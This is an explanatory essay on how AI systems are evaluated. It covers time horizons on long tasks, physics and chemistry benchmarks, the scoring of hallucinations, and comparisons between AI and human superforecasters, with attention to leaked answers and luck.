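METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a task can be before an AI system becomes unlikely to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to show how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Task length means the time a skilled person needs, and the model may be faster or slower.

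The curve has this form:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the odds of success, which are 1 to 1 when p is 50% and 4 to 1 when p is 80%.

If b is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. Halving it twice raises the odds from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%), so a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes.

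The gap grows when the curve is flatter. In November 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. This implies that halving the length of a task raised the model's odds of success by only about half, so going from even odds to 4 to 1 took between three and four halvings. Opus 4.5 was doing unusually well on some long tasks while still failing some short ones. The 50% horizon is useful for judging what was just within the model's reach, but someone who wanted to delegate work without checking it would use the 80% horizon or one for a still higher success rate. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, though the curve is not reliable so far from most of the data.

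Finding the 50% point requires both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. METR's set has few very long tasks, so not many are still too hard for the best models. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR said it didn't have enough long tasks to set a reliable upper limit. This problem is worse for newer models, and if a model completed every task, the tests could only set a lower limit on its horizon. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, because timing three people on a 40-hour task means paying for three weeks of skilled work.

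### Long tasks on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests AI systems on 108 longer office and personal tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the system must claim travel expenses by reading the company's instructions, finding the right amounts among receipts and bank records, and looking up the employee's details in an earlier claim. An email then arrives that changes what the system has to do, and it must ask the user about a discrepancy before submitting the claim.

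The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average percentage of the available credit a system earns per task, and the full-completion score is the percentage of tasks on which it earns full credit. If a system earns 100%, 90% and 50% on three tasks, its partial score is 80% and its full-completion score is 33%.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
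|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

On long tasks, the partial score is normally much higher than the full-completion score. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 independent checkpoints would average 95% of the credit but complete only a quarter of such tasks (0.95 to the power of 27). An expense claim with one wrong account number may be useless, so the full-completion score is the better guide to whether a system can work alone. The partial score is more useful for seeing whether systems are improving.

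The models rarely had trouble with clicking or typing. They forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. These are failures of memory and planning more than of knowledge, and they became more serious as the tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that took people less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that took more than 163 minutes.

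Two people completed each task during quality checks, so the tasks are possible. The checks don't show how often an ordinary office worker would complete one without a mistake, which we would need to know to claim that a system is below human level on these tasks. The scores are from June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is the best model at using a computer. Later results may not be comparable with these scores. For example, *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests an agent that explores new environments to improve itself, uses an August version of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that run offline.

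These results also show that time horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of almost five hours. The newer Opus 4.7 failed more than three quarters of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that took people less than 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon for that kind of work would be well below 45 minutes. A claim that a system can do "five-hour tasks" should therefore include the type of task and the success rate.

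## Testing knowledge of the physical world and of chemistry

A claim that an AI system "understands physics" or "knows chemistry" can refer to any of four abilities: recalling facts, predicting what objects will do, solving scientific problems, and getting a result in a laboratory. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, though people often treat it as evidence of them. For example, a student who can recite the laws of motion may still misjudge a catch.

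Hendrycks and colleagues ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A language model can recall the answer because many texts contain it. The researchers also ask whether a short video is implausible. If the video shows a bottle sinking into the concrete unbroken, the system has to recognize what is happening, which it can't recall from text, and compare it with what should have happened.

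Two other questions are small scientific problems. In the first, the system must give the net force on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 m/s. The answer is zero, because force is mass times acceleration and the object is not accelerating. A system that multiplies the two numbers will answer 6, which is the object's momentum.

The second problem is to predict the shape of sulfur tetrafluoride. Sulfur has six outer electrons and uses four of them to bond with the fluorine atoms, which leaves one unshared pair. The four bonds and the pair repel each other and spread out in five directions, so the four fluorine atoms form a seesaw shape. A system might work this out, or it might remember the word "seesaw", because the molecule is a standard textbook example. To tell the difference, a tester can ask about a less familiar one with the same arrangement, such as the ion IF₄⁺.

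On general knowledge, GPT-4 earned eight of the ten points and GPT-5 nine, so questions at this level can no longer separate strong systems.

### Foreseeing what objects will do

Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them possible and impossible events. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible ones, which suggests they expected something else. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI systems with 1,416 computer-generated videos. The videos test whether a system expects objects to keep existing when hidden, keep their shape, move continuously, and not pass through each other.

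Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the two possible versions, the ball either hits a brick and changes direction or rolls straight on along a clear path. In the two impossible versions, it either passes through the brick or changes direction with nothing in its way. Each movement of the ball is therefore possible in one video and impossible in another, so a system can't succeed by learning which movements look odd.

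Three people rated each video, and their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time on the main set. Guessing would give 50%. The best chatbot-style model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. Among models that predict how a video will continue, the best was Meta's V-JEPA 2, at 57.5%. An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which has much simpler scenes, but only 53.8% on the new set.

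The human score of 96.4% is for the majority vote of three people, which is a higher standard than one person's answers. If their mistakes were independent, each person would need to be right only about 89% of the time for the majority to reach that score. The models' scores are also inflated, because Bordes and colleagues reported the best of several runs for each model. Adjusting for either would still leave a large gap between people and the models.

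A year later, *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.3%. The method runs each frame through an image-recognition network and measures how smoothly the network's output changes from frame to frame. An object that vanishes or jumps tends to make the output change abruptly. The researchers used four such networks and took the result from whichever was most confident.

People judged one video at a time, while the method compared two videos and picked the impossible one, so its 93.3% is not comparable with the human 96.4%. When the videos came from different pairs, the method ranked an impossible video above a possible one 82% of the time. None of the four networks got more than 62% of the pairs right alone, so most of the gain comes from the rule for combining them, and other researchers should check that rule before anyone relies on it. The method gives the same score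 to a video played backwards, so a smashed bottle reassembling itself would be rated as plausible as a bottle smashing. Internò and colleagues say that they have found a correlate of plausibility and that their networks need not represent physics at all.

A video model can also be right for the wrong reason. Researchers usually measure such a model's "surprise" as its error in predicting the rest of the video, averaged over the whole picture. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) measured this error only at the time and place of the impossible event. It tested a small model, partway through its training on video from cameras worn by young children, on 150 pairs of possible and impossible videos from an older benchmark. The model got 66 pairs right by the usual measure, but in 19 of those its error was no higher at the impossible event than at the matching part of the possible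 video, so the extra error came from elsewhere in the picture.

### Predicting real experiments

A harder test is to show a system the start of an event and ask it to produce the rest. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments with liquids, magnets, mirrors, heat and solid objects. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of dominoes. A model gets video of the first domino tipping and has to generate the next five seconds, in which only the dominoes before the duck should fall.

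The resulting benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and the real one. Suppose each video has motion in 100 small squares, and 60 of those squares are the same in both. The overlap is 60 out of the 140 squares that have motion in either video, or 43%. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed each one twice and divided the model's overlap by the overlap between the two real takes. If the takes overlapped by 86%, the model would score 50% on this measure. A score of 100% means matching the experiment as well as a second take does. The best model scored 29.5% overall, and how realistic a model's videos looked was only weakly related to how accurate they were. The test has no human baseline, since people can't generate a video from memory.

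*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) later found problems with 57.6% of the test's samples. One description left out how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, so nobody could have known whether the ball would reach the duck. Some recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the corrections, six newer models scored between about 25% and 35%. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 41% in October 2025 but 16% in April 2026, with the same prompts and scoring, so a result for an online product may not hold for long.

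One model has scored higher under easier conditions. Internò and colleagues had MAGI-1 generate 16 continuations of each video and used their smoothness measure to choose one, which raised its score from 50.0% to 64.5%. MAGI-1 started from three seconds of video, whereas the six models started from a single frame, and its score was calculated using the original method. The gain suggests that a system can recognise a plausible outcome more easily than it can produce one.

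The most recent evidence on general-purpose models comes from multiple-choice questions about videos. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to put shuffled frames in order, predict what would happen next, and say what would happen if something were different, such as a cobbled road in place of ice. Models also had to recognise that some questions could not be answered from the video.

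| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put frames in order | 41% | 83% | 52% | 91% |
| Predict what happens next | 48% | 47% | 48% | 59% |
| Predict the effect of a change | 34% | 45% | 37% | 50% |
| Recognise that the video can't settle the question | 76% | 60% | 47% | 57% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models were far better at ordering frames, but their predictions improved much less, and GPT-6 Sol's did not improve at all. The wrong options were often close to the right one, such as an object stopping just before a line instead of on it, so a model could score low even if its predictions were roughly right. Peng and colleagues list no human scores in their results, so we can't tell how far below people these models score.

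Models may also answer from memory when they should use the video. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical estimates of physical quantities in more than 3,300 cases and found that they relied more on remembered facts than on the video. For example, a model might give 9.8 metres per second squared, the acceleration of a falling ball on Earth, even if the video shows a ball falling on the Moon.

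### Solving scientific problems

AI systems have improved much faster on written science exams, which need no video. *GPQA* (David Rein and colleagues, 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, though they spent over half an hour on each question and could search the web. GPT-4 scored 39%. *GPQA Diamond* is a subset of 198 questions that both specialists who checked them answered correctly and most of the non-specialists didn't.

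*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand contributors, on subjects from classics to quantum physics. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. This guaranteed low scores at the start, so those scores reflected how the questions were chosen as much as what AI couldn't do.

CritPt, which appeared in September 2025, is closer to research. More than fifty physicists wrote its 71 unpublished problems, each the size of one that a supervisor might give a new doctoral student. The answers are numbers, formulas or short programs that are hard to guess and that a computer can check.

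| Test | Human score | Earlier AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | About 70% (specialists hired by OpenAI) | 78% (o1, 2024) | 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | None | 8% (o1, early 2025) | 44% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| CritPt, no tools | None | About 5% (GPT-5, September 2025) | 9% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |

Companies have released several stronger models since these results, so the last column probably understates what the best systems could do by autumn 2026. The CritPt figure is the least safe to rely on, because its set of 71 problems could become saturated as quickly as the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which took fourteen months.

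GPQA Diamond is close to saturated. A score of 94% leaves about a dozen wrong answers, and some of those may be mistakes in the key. The comparison with specialists is also less impressive than it sounds, because each specialist answered questions only in their own field, without the vast reading that a model brings to all three. On Humanity's Last Exam, faulty questions are a bigger concern. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to its text-only questions in chemistry and biology. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the expected answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a few atoms and which is probably a solid. (The organisers' own review put the share of faulty questions in those subjects at about 18%.)

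Exams also give the solver a well-defined question. A physicist who wants to know why an experiment failed has to work out which question to ask, and none of these three tests covers that.

### What chemists know

In ChemBench (2025), Adrian Mirza and colleagues collected 2,788 questions, mostly multiple-choice, on topics from general chemistry to toxicity. Nineteen chemists answered a sample of 236 and could search the web or use chemistry software for some of them. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got almost twice as many right as the best chemist. Several other models beat the average chemist.

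This doesn't mean that o1-preview was twice as good at chemistry. Few chemists know the whole subject, so a test that covers all of it favours a system trained on all of it. For any particular job, it would be fairer to compare the system with people who do that job.

One task the models often failed was counting the signals that a molecule would produce in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique chemists use to identify molecules. The number depends on the molecule's symmetry. All six hydrogen atoms in benzene have identical surroundings, so they give one signal, while ethanol has three kinds of hydrogen and gives three. o1-preview answered only 22% of these questions correctly. The models received each molecule as a line of text and had to work out its shape, whereas the chemists saw a drawing.

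Models also did badly when asked which of two molecules a medicinal chemist would prefer to develop, choosing almost at random. Their confidence ratings were a poor guide to which answers needed checking. When GPT-4 rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on questions about hazard labels, it gave a 1 for the one question it got right and an average of 4 for the six it got wrong.

Newer tests suggest that some of these weaknesses were temporary. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Nicholas Runcie and colleagues, 2025) uses about 800 questions that require a written answer instead of a multiple-choice selection. GPT-4o got 7% right, and the reasoning model o3-mini got between 28% and 59%, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Given NMR data, o3-mini also identified 74% of small molecules correctly, a task that seemed out of reach for earlier models. Models had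 more trouble with pictures. When Nawaf Alampara and colleagues (2025) showed them photographs of laboratories, they named the equipment fairly well but were much worse at judging whether the scene was safe.

### Getting a result in a laboratory

Laboratory work involves problems that an exam leaves out, such as a blocked pipette or a contaminated sample. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, one of the best-documented attempts to have a language model do laboratory work. They connected GPT-4 to a web search, technical manuals, a program that ran code, and a robot that moves liquids, then asked it to carry out the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two well-known ways to join carbon atoms.

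Coscientist searched for suitable conditions, chose which available chemicals to combine, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's instructions. Its first program used the wrong command for the heating device, so it read the manual and corrected the code. Chemical analysis then found signs of both intended products.

Humans built the system, chose the two reactions, stocked the robot with chemicals and carried the sample plates between machines. Boiko and colleagues report that no human made decisions during the experiment. The case is good evidence that a language model could plan and run a routine reaction in 2023, given a prepared laboratory. Chemists have run both reactions for decades, so the case isn't evidence of discovery.

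Claims of discovery need more checking. Also in 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray measurements. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials, mainly because the software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. The interpretation, which an experienced chemist would normally do, was a bigger problem than the robots' work. Testers should therefore have independent chemists confirm what was made before crediting a system with a laboratory result.

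### When a confident answer is false

GPT-4's confident wrong answers about hazard labels illustrate a general problem. A system that hallucinates, or states falsehoods as fact, has less knowledge than its correct answers suggest. Suppose two systems each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 20, and the second makes up answers to them. A user can rely on everything the first one asserts but has to check all 100 answers from the second.

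An ordinary exam hides this difference because it gives zero marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". It even rewards guessing, which Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI gave as one reason why hallucinations persist, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Testers can reveal it by counting three outcomes. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, does this. OpenAI's comparison of two of its models shows how much the extra column matters:

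| Model | Right | Wrong | Didn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but three quarters of its answers were false, about three times as many. If testers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. The right penalty depends on the use, since a false answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film. A large enough penalty would also favour a system that never answers, so testers should report all three numbers.

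Another method is to ask the system for its confidence in each answer and compare that with its accuracy. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the confidence models stated in their answers to it typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Newer models are not always better at identifying questions they can't answer from the information given. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol identified such questions about videos less often than GPT-5.2 did.

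### Whether text is enough to learn how the world works

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a *world model*, an internal picture of how things work that can be used to predict what will happen next. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. The estimate doesn't show that children need this much visual data, since much of it is repetitive and people blind from birth also know that dropped bottles break.

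Some experiments suggest that a system can build a world model from text-like data. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model usually predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was evidently using an internal representation of the board to make its predictions.

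Other models predict well without an accurate picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained one on taxi routes in New York, and it gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist, and closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy to about 67%. A driver who knew the streets would have found a way round. Researchers found similar shortcuts in reasoning tests when they altered the puzzles.

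If models lacked only visual data, those trained on video should do much better. Motamed and colleagues present the argument for expecting this, which is that predicting the next frame of a video requires knowing how things move and fall. The counterargument is that a child can push a cup off a table to see what happens, but a model trained only on video has to guess which events cause which.

So far the results favour those who doubt that a model can learn physics from video alone. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, scored below 60% on IntPhys 2. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) tested a model trained on recordings from children's head cameras, and argues that even the right kind of video may not be enough. Researchers have also examined the internal activity of video models for physical knowledge that their output might not show. *The Invisible Hand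 of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers on several models' internal activity to tell possible from impossible videos, and the classifiers were right only 55 to 68% of the time. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a similar classifier identified a video's visual style 98% of the time but whether it was physically possible only about 58% of the time.

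LeCun's claim is too strong if it means that text can't produce any world model. The Othello model is a counterexample, though a board game with fixed rules is much simpler than a kitchen. His claim is also becoming less relevant to the leading systems, which learn from images as well as text. *PhySimCode* (2026), which tests whether models can turn videos of physical events into working simulations, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did far better than earlier models, but on only ten hand-picked examples.

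The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that these systems describe physical laws much more reliably than they apply them to new scenes. A judge should therefore treat a high score on GPQA Diamond as evidence that a system can solve scientific problems, but not that it can predict what objects will do.

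## Testing forecasts of events that have not happened yet

In a forecasting test, a system estimates how likely future events are, such as a party winning an election or petrol rising above $4 a gallon. Neither of the two main ability lists treats forecasting as a separate item. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, points out that nobody knows the answers yet, so unlike the answers to a written exam, they can't be in a system's training data. Question writers can also ask harder questions as systems improve, so scores are less likely to bunch near the maximum.

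Good forecasting also requires a combination of abilities that most tests measure separately. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists finding information, modelling the world and judging under uncertainty. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes a case that needed all three. The forecaster Bill Flack had to estimate the chance that tests on the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Polonium decays quickly, so Flack first read up on whether scientists could still detect it years after a death. He then considered how it might have got there. Israel or Palestinian rivals could have poisoned Arafat, or somebody could have contaminated the body later to incriminate Israel.

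Two European teams were testing for polonium, and the answer would be yes if either found it. If each had a 40% chance of finding it and their results were independent, the chance of at least one positive result would be 64%. But both teams were testing the same body, so their results would tend to agree, and the right figure would be between 40% and 64%. Someone who knew all the chemistry could still combine the probabilities incorrectly.

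### Calibration and the Brier score

Testers need many forecasts to judge a forecaster. One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. A forecaster is *calibrated* if 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if the answer to a third of the questions in a contest turns out to be yes, someone who answers 33% every time is calibrated.

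The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave for each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

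Exaggerating confidence doesn't improve a forecaster's average Brier score. If events really have a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 100% will score 0 seven times out of ten and 1 the other three times, for a worse average of 0.30.

Scores on different sets of questions are not directly comparable. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, someone who says 5% every time will score 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual questions. The best human forecasters have scored worse than that on harder sets.

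### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, the best-known human forecasters. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest in the early 2010s whose best participants predicted events more accurately than intelligence analysts with access to classified data.

ForecastBench has two types of yes-or-no questions. Software generates the "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their probability.

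In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year, which means many AI systems were already better at forecasting than ordinary people. The gap between the best AI system and the superforecasters was proportionally wider on market questions, where Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores of about 0.059 and 0.039 in spring 2026.

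By July the gap was small enough for FRI to publish a post called *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

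The leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The index is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, so 0.09 becomes 70%. *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*, a post by Lightning Rod Labs, one of the competing companies, listed the superforecasters first overall in July with 69.3% and the company's own system fourth with 67.7%. Those figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104, a gap about half the size of the one between the superforecasters and the best model nine months earlier.

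FRI calls this parity because the difference could be luck. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with a tie or a small superforecaster lead, so they don't show that AI is ahead.

### A human baseline from 2024

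The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the newer AI systems have answered different questions. FRI therefore adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. For a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 on questions where a standard forecaster scored 0.12, and an AI system scored 0.10 on questions where the same forecaster scored 0.14. Both did better than the standard forecaster by 0.04, so the adjustment would rate them equal. The comparison depends on how accurately difficulty is estimated, and FRI says it becomes less reliable with time. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

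Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In figures that Sotala cites from the Good Judgment Project, teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.01 to 0.05 on the scale used here. (The paper's own figures are twice as large because its version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2.) The gap between AI systems and the superforecasters is now at the low end of that range, so teamwork might restore a clear human lead. But ForecastBench uses the median of many people's forecasts, which already cancels out some individual mistakes, so the extra benefit of teamwork would probably be smaller.

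AI developers can also enter many systems, while the human score stays the same. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that one system would eventually beat that score by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating it by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

Early results are especially vulnerable to luck. FRI publishes a preliminary ranking about ten days after a system enters, based only on dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, but by April three had fallen below them as more results came in. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. That is better evidence than a single high-ranking entry, but the entries answer many of the same questions, so the same luck can raise several scores at once.

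### Copying the market price

Another problem is that a system can make a good forecast on ForecastBench by repeating the current market price, which the benchmark can include with the question. A bet that costs 63 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 63%. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, which is close to copying. A system that relies on copying would have no market price to use if a hospital asked how many beds it would need next month.

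Testers can check for this by scoring the price as if it were another forecaster's prediction. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) did so for the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough finished questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it once the results were corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck at the usual 5% threshold. The two that came closest to clearly beating it were one of Cassi's systems and the superforecaster median.

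A high score on market questions therefore shows that a system can use available information, but not that it can improve on the crowd's forecast. The same is true of the human score. The result also doesn't prove that Cassi's system copies the market price, because a forecaster reasoning independently could arrive at a similar number if the price was accurate.

Good Judgment argues that its superforecasters can do better than AI, citing a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and according to its written reasons, it relied on market trackers. Before the cut in September 2025, the superforecasters gave it a probability of 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. But when an event happens, a 92% forecast scores only 0.0064 worse than a 100% forecast on the Brier score, so one correct forecast at 100%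 is little evidence of better judgement.

### Metaculus's contests with expert forecasters

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. The people are its Pro Forecasters, chosen for their forecasting record and how well they explain their reasoning. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest that ran from January to April 2026. The AI systems, or bots, got 297 scored questions, and ten Pros got 99 of the same questions. Metaculus formed the AI team from the ten bots that did best on the other 198, so it didn't select them using the questions on which it compared them with the Pros.

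The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happened, the bots' score was

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}\right)$$

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. For example, if the bots gave a 60% chance to an event that then happened, and the Pros gave it 70%, the bots would score −15.4.

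*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average for every season so far. The table's third column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros put at 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if Pros said 70% | Clear Pro lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
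| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

The Pros have won every season, but the last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck. For spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which would put the bots between 66.7% and 71.7% in the third column. The Pros led "by a large margin" only in the seasons up to mid-2025, although Good Judgment wrote in July that they had done so in all these contests.

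Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Combining forecasts may help the bots more than the Pros because the Pros have already discussed the questions, which makes their mistakes more alike. Adding weak bots doesn't help, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

Forecasting performance also depends on the harness, the software around the model. Metaculus's February 2026 projection that AI models would overtake the Pros by mid-2027 covered only single models with a standard prompt. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own research and other studies, estimates that a good harness improves forecasting about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Anyone who claims that AI matches expert forecasters should therefore specify whether they mean a chatbot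 or a team of specialised systems.

### The first AI win of a Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks people and bots together. Each season has about fifty questions, and forecasters earn more points by being closer to the right answer for longer. In spring 2026, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September 2026, a bot won for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other bots came second and fifth, and people third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

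The Cup results are weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros, because fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck and the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches.

Rankings in an open contest also depend on who takes part seriously. One of Metaculus's simpler bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, mostly because many other entrants skipped a large share of the questions. Only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of them, and the bot also ranked 33rd in that group, in the lower half.

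Human forecasters now use AI to do research, so their results no longer reflect human ability alone. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. A test of what people can do alone now has to forbid such help, but a test of whether a bot can replace a working forecaster should allow it.

### Leaked answers in tests on past events

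Live tests are slow because the testers have to wait for events. Many developers therefore use *backtesting*, in which a system forecasts events whose outcomes people already know, using only information from before the event. Developers can repeat the same questions after every change to the system, whereas a human forecaster would remember the answers. But backtesting loses the main advantage of forecasting as a test, which is that the system cannot have learned the outcomes in training.

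The outcome of a past event can leak to a model through its training data or through a search, for example on a page that was first published before the event and updated afterwards. Telling the model to ignore the outcome is not enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study that the Metaculus review cites, found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore what they had learned and models that had never learned it.

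Even a few leaks can matter when the claimed lead is small. AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a system read 20 results for each question, and leaks were independent, 28% of questions would have at least one leak. The lead of 0.003 would disappear if leaks had given the system perfect scores on 3% of the questions.

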